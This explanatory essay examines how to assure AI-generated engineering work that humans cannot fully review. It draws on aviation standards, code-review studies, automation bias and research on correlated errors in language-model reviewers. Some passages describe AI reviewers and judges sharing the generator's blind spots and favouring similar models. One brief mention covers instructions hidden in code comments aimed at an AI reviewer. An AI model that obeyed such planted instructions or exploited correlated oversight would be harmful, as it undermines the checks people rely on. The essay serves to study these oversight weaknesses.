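# Assurance of AI-generated engineering work that people cannot fully inspect

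## What is engineering assurance, and what changes when AI produces the work?

Engineering assurance is the work of using recorded evidence to justify confidence that a product meets its requirements and is acceptable for its use. Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial plant do this, usually under a published standard and often under a regulator's oversight. The evidence concerns artefacts, which are individual work products such as source files, CAD models, stress analyses and test reports. Until recently, people produced these artefacts themselves or with well-understood tools. AI systems now produce them too, and an AI system in this role is called a generator. Its use raises the question of what can justify relying on an artefact that no person has fully inspected.

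Assurance was hard before AI. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) describes an ideal in which engineers list every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong, then give reasons and evidence that no harm will follow. Both lists are potentially infinite and budgets are limited, so assurance is never a guarantee, and it makes sense to spend effort in proportion to risk.

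### One function, from requirement to test

Take the altitude-hold mode of an autopilot, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, use as an example when they lay out how engineers build critical systems. (The figures below are illustrative.)

Engineers start by describing the software's environment: the aeroplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the crew, and the sensors and how often they fail. Then they write the requirement, which specifies an effect on the world but not the mechanism for achieving it. For example, the aeroplane must stay within 100 feet of the selected altitude while the mode is engaged. Next, they analyse hazards by looking for circumstances in which the function could do harm, such as the autopilot pitching the nose down without a command. They derive safety requirements from these hazards. In civil aviation, these requirements include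 a general rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, so one bad altitude sensor must not be enough to put the aeroplane into a dive.

The engineers then decide how the function will work and write a specification, a version of the requirement precise enough to check an artefact against. One line might require the function to disconnect the autopilot and warn the crew if the two altitude sources differ by more than 200 feet for longer than one second. A programmer turns that line into a short comparison routine. Testers run the routine on sources that agree, sources that differ by 199 feet and by 201 feet, and values that no healthy sensor would send. Throughout, the team records links in both directions between each requirement and its design, code and tests, a practice called traceability. In aviation, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, every line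 of code must link to a specific requirement, and every requirement must have a test.

Verification shows that an artefact meets its specification, while validation shows that the requirements and the finished product suit the real need. If the programmer writes the comparison in metres where the specification has feet, a reviewer or a boundary test will probably catch the error during verification. If the code meets its specification but ice blocks both altitude sources in the same way, the sources will agree with each other and both be wrong. Every test will still pass, because nobody wrote that case into the specification. More testing against the same specification will not reveal the problem, because the weakness is in specification fidelity, meaning how well a specification captures the requirement it stands for.

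Bloomfield and Rushby report no modern aircraft accident caused by failed verification, and they trace the accidents that did happen to requirements that engineers had not properly validated. Their example is MCAS, the automatic pitch-trim function involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its developers had not dealt with the hazards of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The claim is a summary by two experienced practitioners, and the paper gives no list of accidents to support it. Rushby had made nearly the same claim nine years earlier, so the two statements are hardly independent. The record is still remarkable because the verification methods are ordinary: code review, static analysis (automated examination of code without running it) and testing, with very little formal proof.

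Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the applicable regulations. In the United States the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It first establishes, in consultation with the manufacturer, which regulations and special conditions apply to a new aircraft, and the manufacturer then proposes how it will comply. For software, manufacturers usually propose to follow DO-178C, a set of guidelines that an industry committee issued in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance, though not necessarily the only one, and European regulators accept the same text. The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, so nobody certifies the comparison routine by itself.

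Auditors examine whether people followed their declared process, while verification examines the artefact that the process produced. Audit findings can affect later projects. Under the FAA circular, a developer who wants to use an older accepted process for new software must show that the process has no known deficiencies, including any that auditors have found.

### Criticality levels

A criticality level is the grade that a standard assigns to a component according to the harm its failure could cause. The grade determines how much evidence the developer must provide, so an aircraft's flight controls require more than its cabin reading lights. US rules for large aircraft similarly require worse failures to be rarer. A catastrophic failure, one that could prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes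 of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby give the corresponding probability as below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

DO-178C has five levels. The software vendor Ansys lists how many objectives a developer must satisfy at each level and how many of those require independence. Independence means that those who produce the work are separate from those who check it, so that one error is unlikely to affect both.

| Level | Failure condition | Effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
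|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Possible loss of the aircraft and fatal injuries | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Multiple injuries or deaths possible; significant impact on crew or performance | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Discomfort or minor injury; significant crew action; reduced safety margins | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Slightly reduced margins, slightly more crew workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | 0 |

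The International Federation of Airworthiness lists flight controls and autopilots as typically Level A, brakes as Level B and flight management systems as Level C. Each aircraft's safety assessment sets the actual level, based on what would happen to that aircraft if the function failed.

Most of the extra objectives in the table are added between Levels D and C. From C to A, the total rises by only nine, but the number that require independence rises from 5 to 30. The levels above C are therefore stricter largely because they require more independent checking, which is harder to achieve if the same AI model can write both the code and its tests.

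Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, a NASA project for the FAA, reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C level by level. At Level D, at the low end of the scale, the main argument has two parts. The high-level software requirements must properly refine the system requirements, and the executable code must satisfy the high-level requirements. The evidence for the code consists of test cases, results and trace data, and neither part depends on anyone having read the source code. The FAA does not count source code as part of the approved design data at this level. Existing practice therefore has some room for unread code, as long as little depends on it. From Level C upwards, the developer must also justify the low-level requirements and the software architecture, so the argument covers the program's internal design as well.

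Other industries have their own scales. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics in industrial equipment, uses safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, derives from it and uses automotive safety integrity levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. These scales don't convert exactly to the aircraft levels, but NASA's software engineering handbook places ASIL D alongside Levels A and B.

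### Two grounds for accepting an artefact

An engineering organisation normally accepts the comparison routine as fit to go into the aircraft either because a competent person has reviewed it, with tests and analysis in support, or because a qualified tool produced it. Tool qualification is the formal demonstration that people can rely on a tool without checking its output in full.

*Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007), a guide for the FAA under the earlier DO-178B, explains that a tool that can introduce errors into airborne software needs qualification only if nobody verifies its output. Developers had to verify the result of each step anyway, so they had little reason to pay for qualifying the tool, and many used unqualified tools successfully on certified projects. In practice, assurance has depended mostly on human review. Regulators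 also assume more broadly that engineers are competent. The methods in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) supplement engineering and operational judgment, which is the basis of any showing of compliance.

AI output can lack both grounds. When a person writes the routine, at least one engineer has understood it before review, but when a generator writes it, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. If artefacts arrive faster than reviewers can read them, some go unread.

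Qualification does not obviously fill the gap. The development tools that Kornecki discusses basically translate one artefact into another, as a compiler turns source code into machine code, so the input largely determines what a correct output would be. A request in ordinary English leaves much more open. If an engineer asks a generator for a routine that disconnects the autopilot when the altitude sources disagree, the generator has to supply design decisions such as the threshold, the delay and the treatment of a dead sensor. Qualification also faces more formal obstacles, including DO-178B's expectation that a qualifiable tool gives the same output for the same input, and the need for details of a tool's internals that vendors rarely disclose.

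An artefact may therefore work and pass its tests even though no one has read it and it did not come from a qualified source. It may well be better than what a tired engineer would have written, but the usual reasons for relying on it are missing. Aviation's good record does not supply them, because that record was achieved with software made in the established way. Rushby makes the more general point that when methods of assurance or kinds of system change, it becomes unclear how relevant the historical record is.

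### AI-written artefacts and learned models

The phrase "AI-generated engineering" covers two situations that call for different remedies.

In one, AI writes a conventional artefact, such as the comparison routine, the CAD model of the bracket that holds the autopilot's actuator, or the calculation that shows the bracket will not crack. A competent person could read the code, check the bracket's dimensions and material, and redo the calculation's steps and load cases. Reviewers lack only the time to do this, and an organisation could in principle buy more of it. All the older methods of verification still apply.

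In the other, the artefact is itself a learned model, a component whose behaviour comes from training on data. Suppose a neural network replaces the whole altitude-hold routine. The network consists of a large array of numbers, the weights. An engineer can print them, but no amount of reading will reveal the place where the autopilot disconnects at 200 feet, because there may not be one. The behaviour may still be there, spread over thousands of weights, or it may be there for most inputs and absent for a few.

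Bloomfield and Rushby argue that showing an implementation meets its specification depends largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Engineers must then treat the component as a black box and fall back on random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failure), which Bloomfield and Rushby think give very low confidence. Both have a background in critical systems and say they are not AI researchers, so their paper is better evidence of what assurance demands than of what AI research may eventually offer. They suggest adding a guard, a simple and strongly assured component that checks the learned model's behaviour while it runs. In the altitude-hold case, a guard might block any pitch command outside fixed limits. A guard makes sense where checking a result is easier than producing it, and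 it is a conventional artefact that people can read.

A single product can contain both. For example, one generator might write the code that trains a learned model, and another might draw the housing that holds it. In either situation, someone still has to do the validation, such as deciding whether 200 feet is the right threshold and whether ice could fool both sensors. If AI also drafts the requirements and the hazard analysis, the unread work includes the step to which Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents.

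### Evidence in place of a reader

DO-178C allows alternative methods if the developer explains why they still meet the safety objectives. This is hard because, as Rushby points out, DO-178C contains no explicit rationale for its own methods. When Holloway and Graydon looked for why compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable requirements should be enough at Level D, they found no reason in the text and had to write down that showing these things "is sufficient". A developer who wants to do without a human reader therefore cannot look up what the reader contributed, and has to make a new argument that the objectives are still met. One recognised way to do this is with an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

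Four kinds of evidence might support an assurance argument. Process evidence records how the generator and the people working with it made the artefact, including the instructions, versions and changes. Automatic checks and proofs come from a checker, a program that accepts or rejects an artefact by a fixed rule. They can cover every line without a person reading it, but only for the properties in the specification. Structural coverage measures the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that its tests have exercised. In sampling, people examine some of the artefacts closely and use the results to infer how many of the rest are likely to be defective.

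## How much AI output can human reviewers check?

Human review is limited by how many lines a person can read in an hour and how many of the faults in those lines they notice. The best measurements of both come from software, where developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a package of edits that a colleague examines before it is added to the main code. These figures apply to CAD models and stress analyses only by analogy.

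### More changes, not enough reviewers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, and subtracted company-wide trends estimated from colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level, though the size of the effect is less certain than its direction because developers chose when to start. The raw count rose further, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, and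 the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
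| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Percentages don't show the full change, because there were about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99, even though people reviewed more than twice as many changes. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three reviews a month throughout. Most of the additional reviews were silent approvals, meaning approvals without comments. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found no problems, but it leaves no record of what the reviewer examined, and assurance requires recorded evidence.

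The company saw no obvious loss of quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This counts against the assumption that human reading was maintaining quality. The results, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, come from two measures that they note miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The results also come from a customer-support platform, where a bad change can be reversed the next day, whereas an aircraft maker has to justify its confidence before the first flight.

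Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University used a much wider sample in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). It covered 300 million work events from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies, recorded between 2021 and March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. They compared each company with itself before and after it adopted AI. After coding agents arrived, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which companies completed features showed no statistically significant change. The average wait between submitting a change and merging it grew from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Companies moved people into review, and the share of employees doing it rose by 14%, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores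 de software* (2026). Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, had described a preliminary version of the study, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, which also found no significant rise in features shipped.

When changes are produced faster than people can review them, a company can let them wait or accept them with less reading. Chen and Stratton found longer waits. At the company He et al. studied, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, but the company kept pace mainly by letting work bypass human review.

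Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, express the constraint as an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can stand in for the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. To see what that implies, take the standard constant-elasticity formula and give AI effort *A* and human effort *H* equal weight (an illustrative choice):

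Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* are both 1, output *Y* is 1. Tripling *A* while *H* stays fixed raises output by 24%, and no amount of AI effort can raise it by more than 26%. Human effort in this model includes much besides review, such as deciding what to build, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of review. It may still explain why writing code faster has produced so little extra finished software.

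Some evidence points the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Open-source maintainers seem to have become more careful as agents became common. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones were examined only by their own developer. Independent review may therefore look more common for agent work than for human work, or less common, depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. Under a standard that demands independence, that developer probably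 should not count, because the person who wrote the request may share any misunderstanding in it.

### The Bun port

Jarred Sumner described a more extreme case in July 2026. AI ported Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

At 300 lines an hour, reading that many lines once takes about 1,785 hours, or nearly 45 forty-hour weeks. The supervising engineer had 88 hours in 11 eight-hour days. Reading everything in that time would have required a rate of more than 6,000 lines an hour, with no time left to direct the work. At 300 lines an hour, it would have taken a team of about twenty, all reading eight hours a day and doing nothing else. The decision to accept the port must therefore have rested on something other than a complete reading by its supervisor during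 those 11 days.

Engineers can gather other evidence about a port without reading half a million lines, and more of it is available than for most new software. The old program shows what the new one should do, so engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, or run the old program's tests on its replacement. How much those tests prove depends on how much of the program's behaviour they exercise. Rust's compiler also rejects many kinds of memory error, except in code explicitly marked as unsafe. The altitude-hold routine would be harder to check if a generator wrote it from a new requirement, because there would be no earlier routine to compare it with. A port can also reproduce the old program's mistakes exactly, including any that came from a mistaken requirement.

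Three hundred lines an hour is a generous rate by the standards of the inspection literature, which starts with *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976) by Michael Fagan, an IBM engineer. In his formal procedure, a team of about four people studies the code individually and then goes through it together in a meeting that one of them moderates. The programmer corrects the errors, and the moderator checks the corrections. For systems software, Fagan gave rates of about 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. He called these rates conservative and allowed much faster ones for ordinary business applications. At his systems rates, a four-person inspection of 535,496 lines would take about 31,400 person-hours, more than fifteen years of one person's work.

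Later studies examined lighter kinds of review. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate for a person reviewing alone. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which studied about 2,500 reviews at the network-equipment company Cisco, recommended staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour. Cohen's employer sold code-review software, which is a reason for some caution, though it had no obvious interest in telling customers to go slowly.

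How much code people can check also depends on how much time they are willing to spend reviewing it. DX's *What are code reviews even for*, a newsletter from a company that measures developer productivity, reports that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code. In a forty-hour week that is 2.8 hours, or 840 lines at 300 lines an hour. At that rate, one developer would need about twelve years to read the Bun port once.

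### What a reading finds

Even with enough time, reviewers can miss many defects. Kemerer and Paulk used records from a training course in which engineers logged their own defects and review times. At 200 lines an hour or less, individual code reviews caught somewhat more than half of the defects, and design reviews caught nearly two thirds. The engineers were reviewing their own small programs, so they already knew what the code was for. Someone reviewing AI-generated code has the advantage of not having written it, but may have to work out the design from the code alone.

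Fagan's inspections did better. In one application program he reported on, they caught 82% of all the errors that were eventually found. Such figures tend to be too high because they leave out errors that nobody found. The best results also came from the most expensive procedure, so Fagan's detection rate doesn't show how many errors one person would catch by skimming a change.

If the 535,496 lines contained one defect per thousand (an illustrative rate), a reading that caught half of them would take at least 1,785 hours and leave about 268 defects. A second reader with the same success rate would halve the remainder if the two readers missed defects independently. They probably wouldn't, since a defect that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the next. When an organisation reads only a sample, missed defects also make the whole batch look better than it is.

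Reviewers tend to find fewer defects per line when they work quickly or review large changes. At Cisco, in 87% of cases where reviewers went faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per thousand lines than average. Cohen recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, because defects found per line dropped off in larger changes. Neither pattern proves that reviewers missed more defects. Reviewers may go quickly through code that is simple and contains fewer faults, and Cohen had no independent count of the defects present. Still, the advice is consistent with reviewers getting tired.

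Large AI-assisted changes make that advice harder to follow. *Scaling Code Reviews*, a company account by Appajodu and Boyapati of work at the business-software maker Salesforce, reports that code volume rose by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviewing that many lines at 300 an hour takes more than three hours. Yet review time for the largest changes stopped rising and in some cases fell, which Appajodu and Boyapati took as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with those changes. That is their interpretation of internal data, and better tools could also shorten reviews.

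Developers report the same difficulty. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of AI coding agents, recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey service. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Large or multi-file changes were difficult to review for 55%, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Only 2% said reviewing agent-generated code was generally not challenging.

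The sample does not represent developers as a whole, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions in screening, many because people had completed them suspiciously quickly. It is also unclear why 52% of respondents said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Some may have given the agent less to do so that they could keep up, and others may have defined careful review loosely. Wu and colleagues recorded only what developers said about their habits, so the survey does not show which explanation is right.

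Errors that look plausible deserve more attention than the length of the code, because giving reviewers more time won't necessarily help them find such errors. Mistakes in human-written code often come with other signs of trouble, such as confused names or a half-finished comment, and experienced reviewers learn to slow down when they see them. An AI can write an altitude comparison that uses the wrong unit but has clear names and a sensible comment.

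### Relying on the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to look less hard for evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish two errors that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a reviewer might overlook a fault because an automated scan reported no problems. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's recommendation although other available information shows that it is wrong. For example, a reviewer might accept an agent's explanation of a strange threshold even though the specification they have open contradicts it.

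Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested students on a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually, but not always, right, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Both groups could see the same instruments, so the aid apparently changed how students watched them. The participants were students in a laboratory, not certified pilots or software engineers, so the exact gap is unlikely to carry over to code review. But the cause probably does: people have little reason to keep checking a machine that is usually right.

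Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that is closer to engineering. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. This overconfidence is worse for assurance than weaker code alone, because reviewers often use the author's confidence to decide where to look.

The survey found a related weakness in how developers supervise agents' actions while the agents write code. An agent may ask permission to run a command, read a file of passwords or change a production setting, and the effects do not appear in the code a reviewer later sees. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident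 or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. Heavier users may hear about more incidents and also face more requests, which could explain the difference, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, respondents working on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other respondents did.

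Many reviewers clearly noticed that changes needed more care once coding agents were in use. After the agents arrived at the companies that Chen and Stratton studied, the share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, and comments per change rose by 35%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month. But these figures count the objections that reviewers raised, not the faults they missed because of automation bias. A reviewer can catch twice as many faults and still let more through if the number of faults has tripled.

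Telling reviewers to concentrate harder is a weak remedy for missed faults. An organisation would learn more by planting known faults in the review queue and measuring how many its own reviewers miss at their usual speed and on its own kind of code. Detection rates from 1976 or from a training course cannot provide that figure.

### If review was never about finding defects

A common reply is that code review was never mainly a way to find defects, so its poor detection rate matters less than it seems. The premise is well supported. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. Agarwal and colleagues list other purposes that earlier research had identified, including knowledge transfer, training newcomers, team awareness and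 governance.

The reply works fairly well for ordinary commercial software, which has tests, gradual releases and a quick way to undo mistakes. It works much less well for assurance. When a developer offers a review as evidence that a flight-control routine meets its specification, the strength of that evidence depends on the reviewer's ability to find violations. If that ability is modest, the developer needs other evidence, however much the team learned from the review. Counting comments also understates the review's contribution to quality, since one comment about a real defect can matter more than fifty about naming.

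Review also can't serve its other purposes if nobody reads the code. An approval without comments spreads no knowledge, and neither does a change that nobody opens. The loss may not show up for months, until, for example, an autopilot disconnects for no apparent reason and somebody has to find the cause under pressure, in a program that no engineer has ever understood. AI may help with the diagnosis, but someone still has to judge whether its explanation is right, with no earlier understanding of the design to check it against.

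Shared understanding also helps reviewers catch the mistakes that are hardest to find by checking against a specification. A reviewer who knows how the aeroplane works may ask what happens when the altitude sources ice over, even though the comparison routine meets its specification. Defect-detection rates don't count such questions. An AI reviewer might ask the same question if given enough information about the aircraft. But a human reviewer has to understand both the code and its surroundings to ask it, and reading is one of the main ways engineers come to understand them.

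This gives an organisation a reason to reserve some time for people to read the work, even where machines find more defects. Reviewers might spend that time on the interfaces between components, the parts whose failure would do most harm, and the decisions a generator made without instructions. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer with ten hours a week can read 3,000 lines in that week. That is far too little to cover the Bun port, but enough to study a comparison routine, its tests and the hazard analysis behind it with some care.

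## Can AI systems review AI output reliably?

An AI reviewer can read every line of every change, and most pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied eventually got an AI review. How far this can replace human reading depends on how many defects the AI reviewer finds and how often it objects to sound work. It also depends on whether the reviewer overlooks the same mistakes the generator made, which is harder to measure.

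### The case for replacing human inspection

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that coding agents have made most human review of code unnecessary. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run tests and try again when something fails. The paper draws on earlier evidence and contains no new data.

Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge through a team. A human reviewer usually sees only the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, its tests, its history and the project's documentation, then write a fix and test it. He also argues that keeping people as mandatory reviewers of agent-written code is a dead end, because they can't keep up and eventually approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. The rise in silent approvals at He and colleagues'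 company fits this description well.

The evidence that agents can do the job is weaker. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The share that agents could resolve rose from about 2% to over 70% in roughly two years. But those agents were given a description of each problem, while a reviewer of the altitude-hold routine has to find any problem without one. Monperrus also cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which AI review comments were often comparable to those of trained people. On security, *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which seven language models consistently beat leading static-analysis tools at detecting defects during code review.

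Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable, so the proposal doesn't cover a flight-control routine. He also concedes that a model may fail to notice the kinds of mistake it tends to make. An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewer in a code comment, and he concedes that this threat has no complete defence. His main remedy for missed defects is to run several independent agents and approve a change only if they all agree. This works only to the extent that the agents really are independent.

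### Independent authors can make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right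 on more than 99.9% of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from a flaw in the specification. One explanation they suggested was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way.

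Supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally claimed only that several versions used together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that the method is useless. They had also warned that their result came from a single small problem.

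In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents the same specification, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was computing the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

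Using a different company's agent often did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, because many other mistakes were not shared. The experiment had agents write programs, not review them, but a reviewer that would make a mistake itself, such as computing the wrong circle, seems likely to approve a program that makes the same mistake.

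### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 10% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. To allow for dependence, let φ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if knowing what one reviewer missed says nothing about the other, and 1 if they miss exactly the same defects. Ron and colleagues used the same measure to compare program failures. When both reviewers have the same miss rate *p*:

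P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.1 and φ = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Out of 1,000 defects, the first reviewer misses 100 and the second catches 45 of those, so 55 get past both. If their misses were independent, the second would catch 90 and 10 would get past both. If the miss rates differ, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

| Each reviewer misses | Both miss, φ = 0 | Both miss, φ = 0.25 | Both miss, φ = 0.5 |
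|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| Two thirds | 44.4% | 50.0% | 55.6% |

Correlation between two reviewers' misses does proportionally more damage when the reviewers are good. If each misses 10% of errors, a correlation of 0.5 makes them 5.5 times as likely to both miss an error as independent reviewers would be. If each misses two-thirds of errors, the same correlation makes this only 1.25 times as likely, because two weak reviewers would both miss many errors even if they were independent.

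Independence between reviewers also increases false alarms when one objection is enough to block a change, as under Monperrus's rule. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound changes. Together they would block 19% of sound changes if their false alarms were independent, and 14.5% if their false alarms had a correlation of 0.5.

### How similar are language models' mistakes?

The value 0.5 is only an illustration. The two largest studies of shared errors used related measures, but their figures can't be used directly in the formula.

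Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by the company Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably cluster on them too.

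More accurate models shared more of their errors. According to the researchers' regression for HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both err. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points on HELM, but nearly seven on the Hugging Face data. Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore help less than it seems, especially if both models are good.

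Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marking model, because any wrong answer that matched the key counted as correct. An AI code reviewer could similarly approve a defect if it would have made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this effect more directly. They measured the similarity of two models as:

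κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than this, and higher values mean that their mistakes are more alike. Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

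For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. If that continues, AI reviewers will make more similar mistakes as people come to depend on them more. But the researchers showed only a correlation, and they measured similarity with multiple-choice questions. The models in both studies are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026. Neither study measured how often two reviewers miss the same defect in a program.

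### How many code defects do AI reviewers find?

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that language models may accept faulty code or reject sound code when they judge it by reasoning alone, without running it.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of known defects, provides the clearest recent figures on how many defects AI reviewers miss. The best AI systems found about a third of its 174 verified cases. In the training-course records described earlier, people reading at a careful pace caught somewhat more than half, but those were different defects in small programs, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

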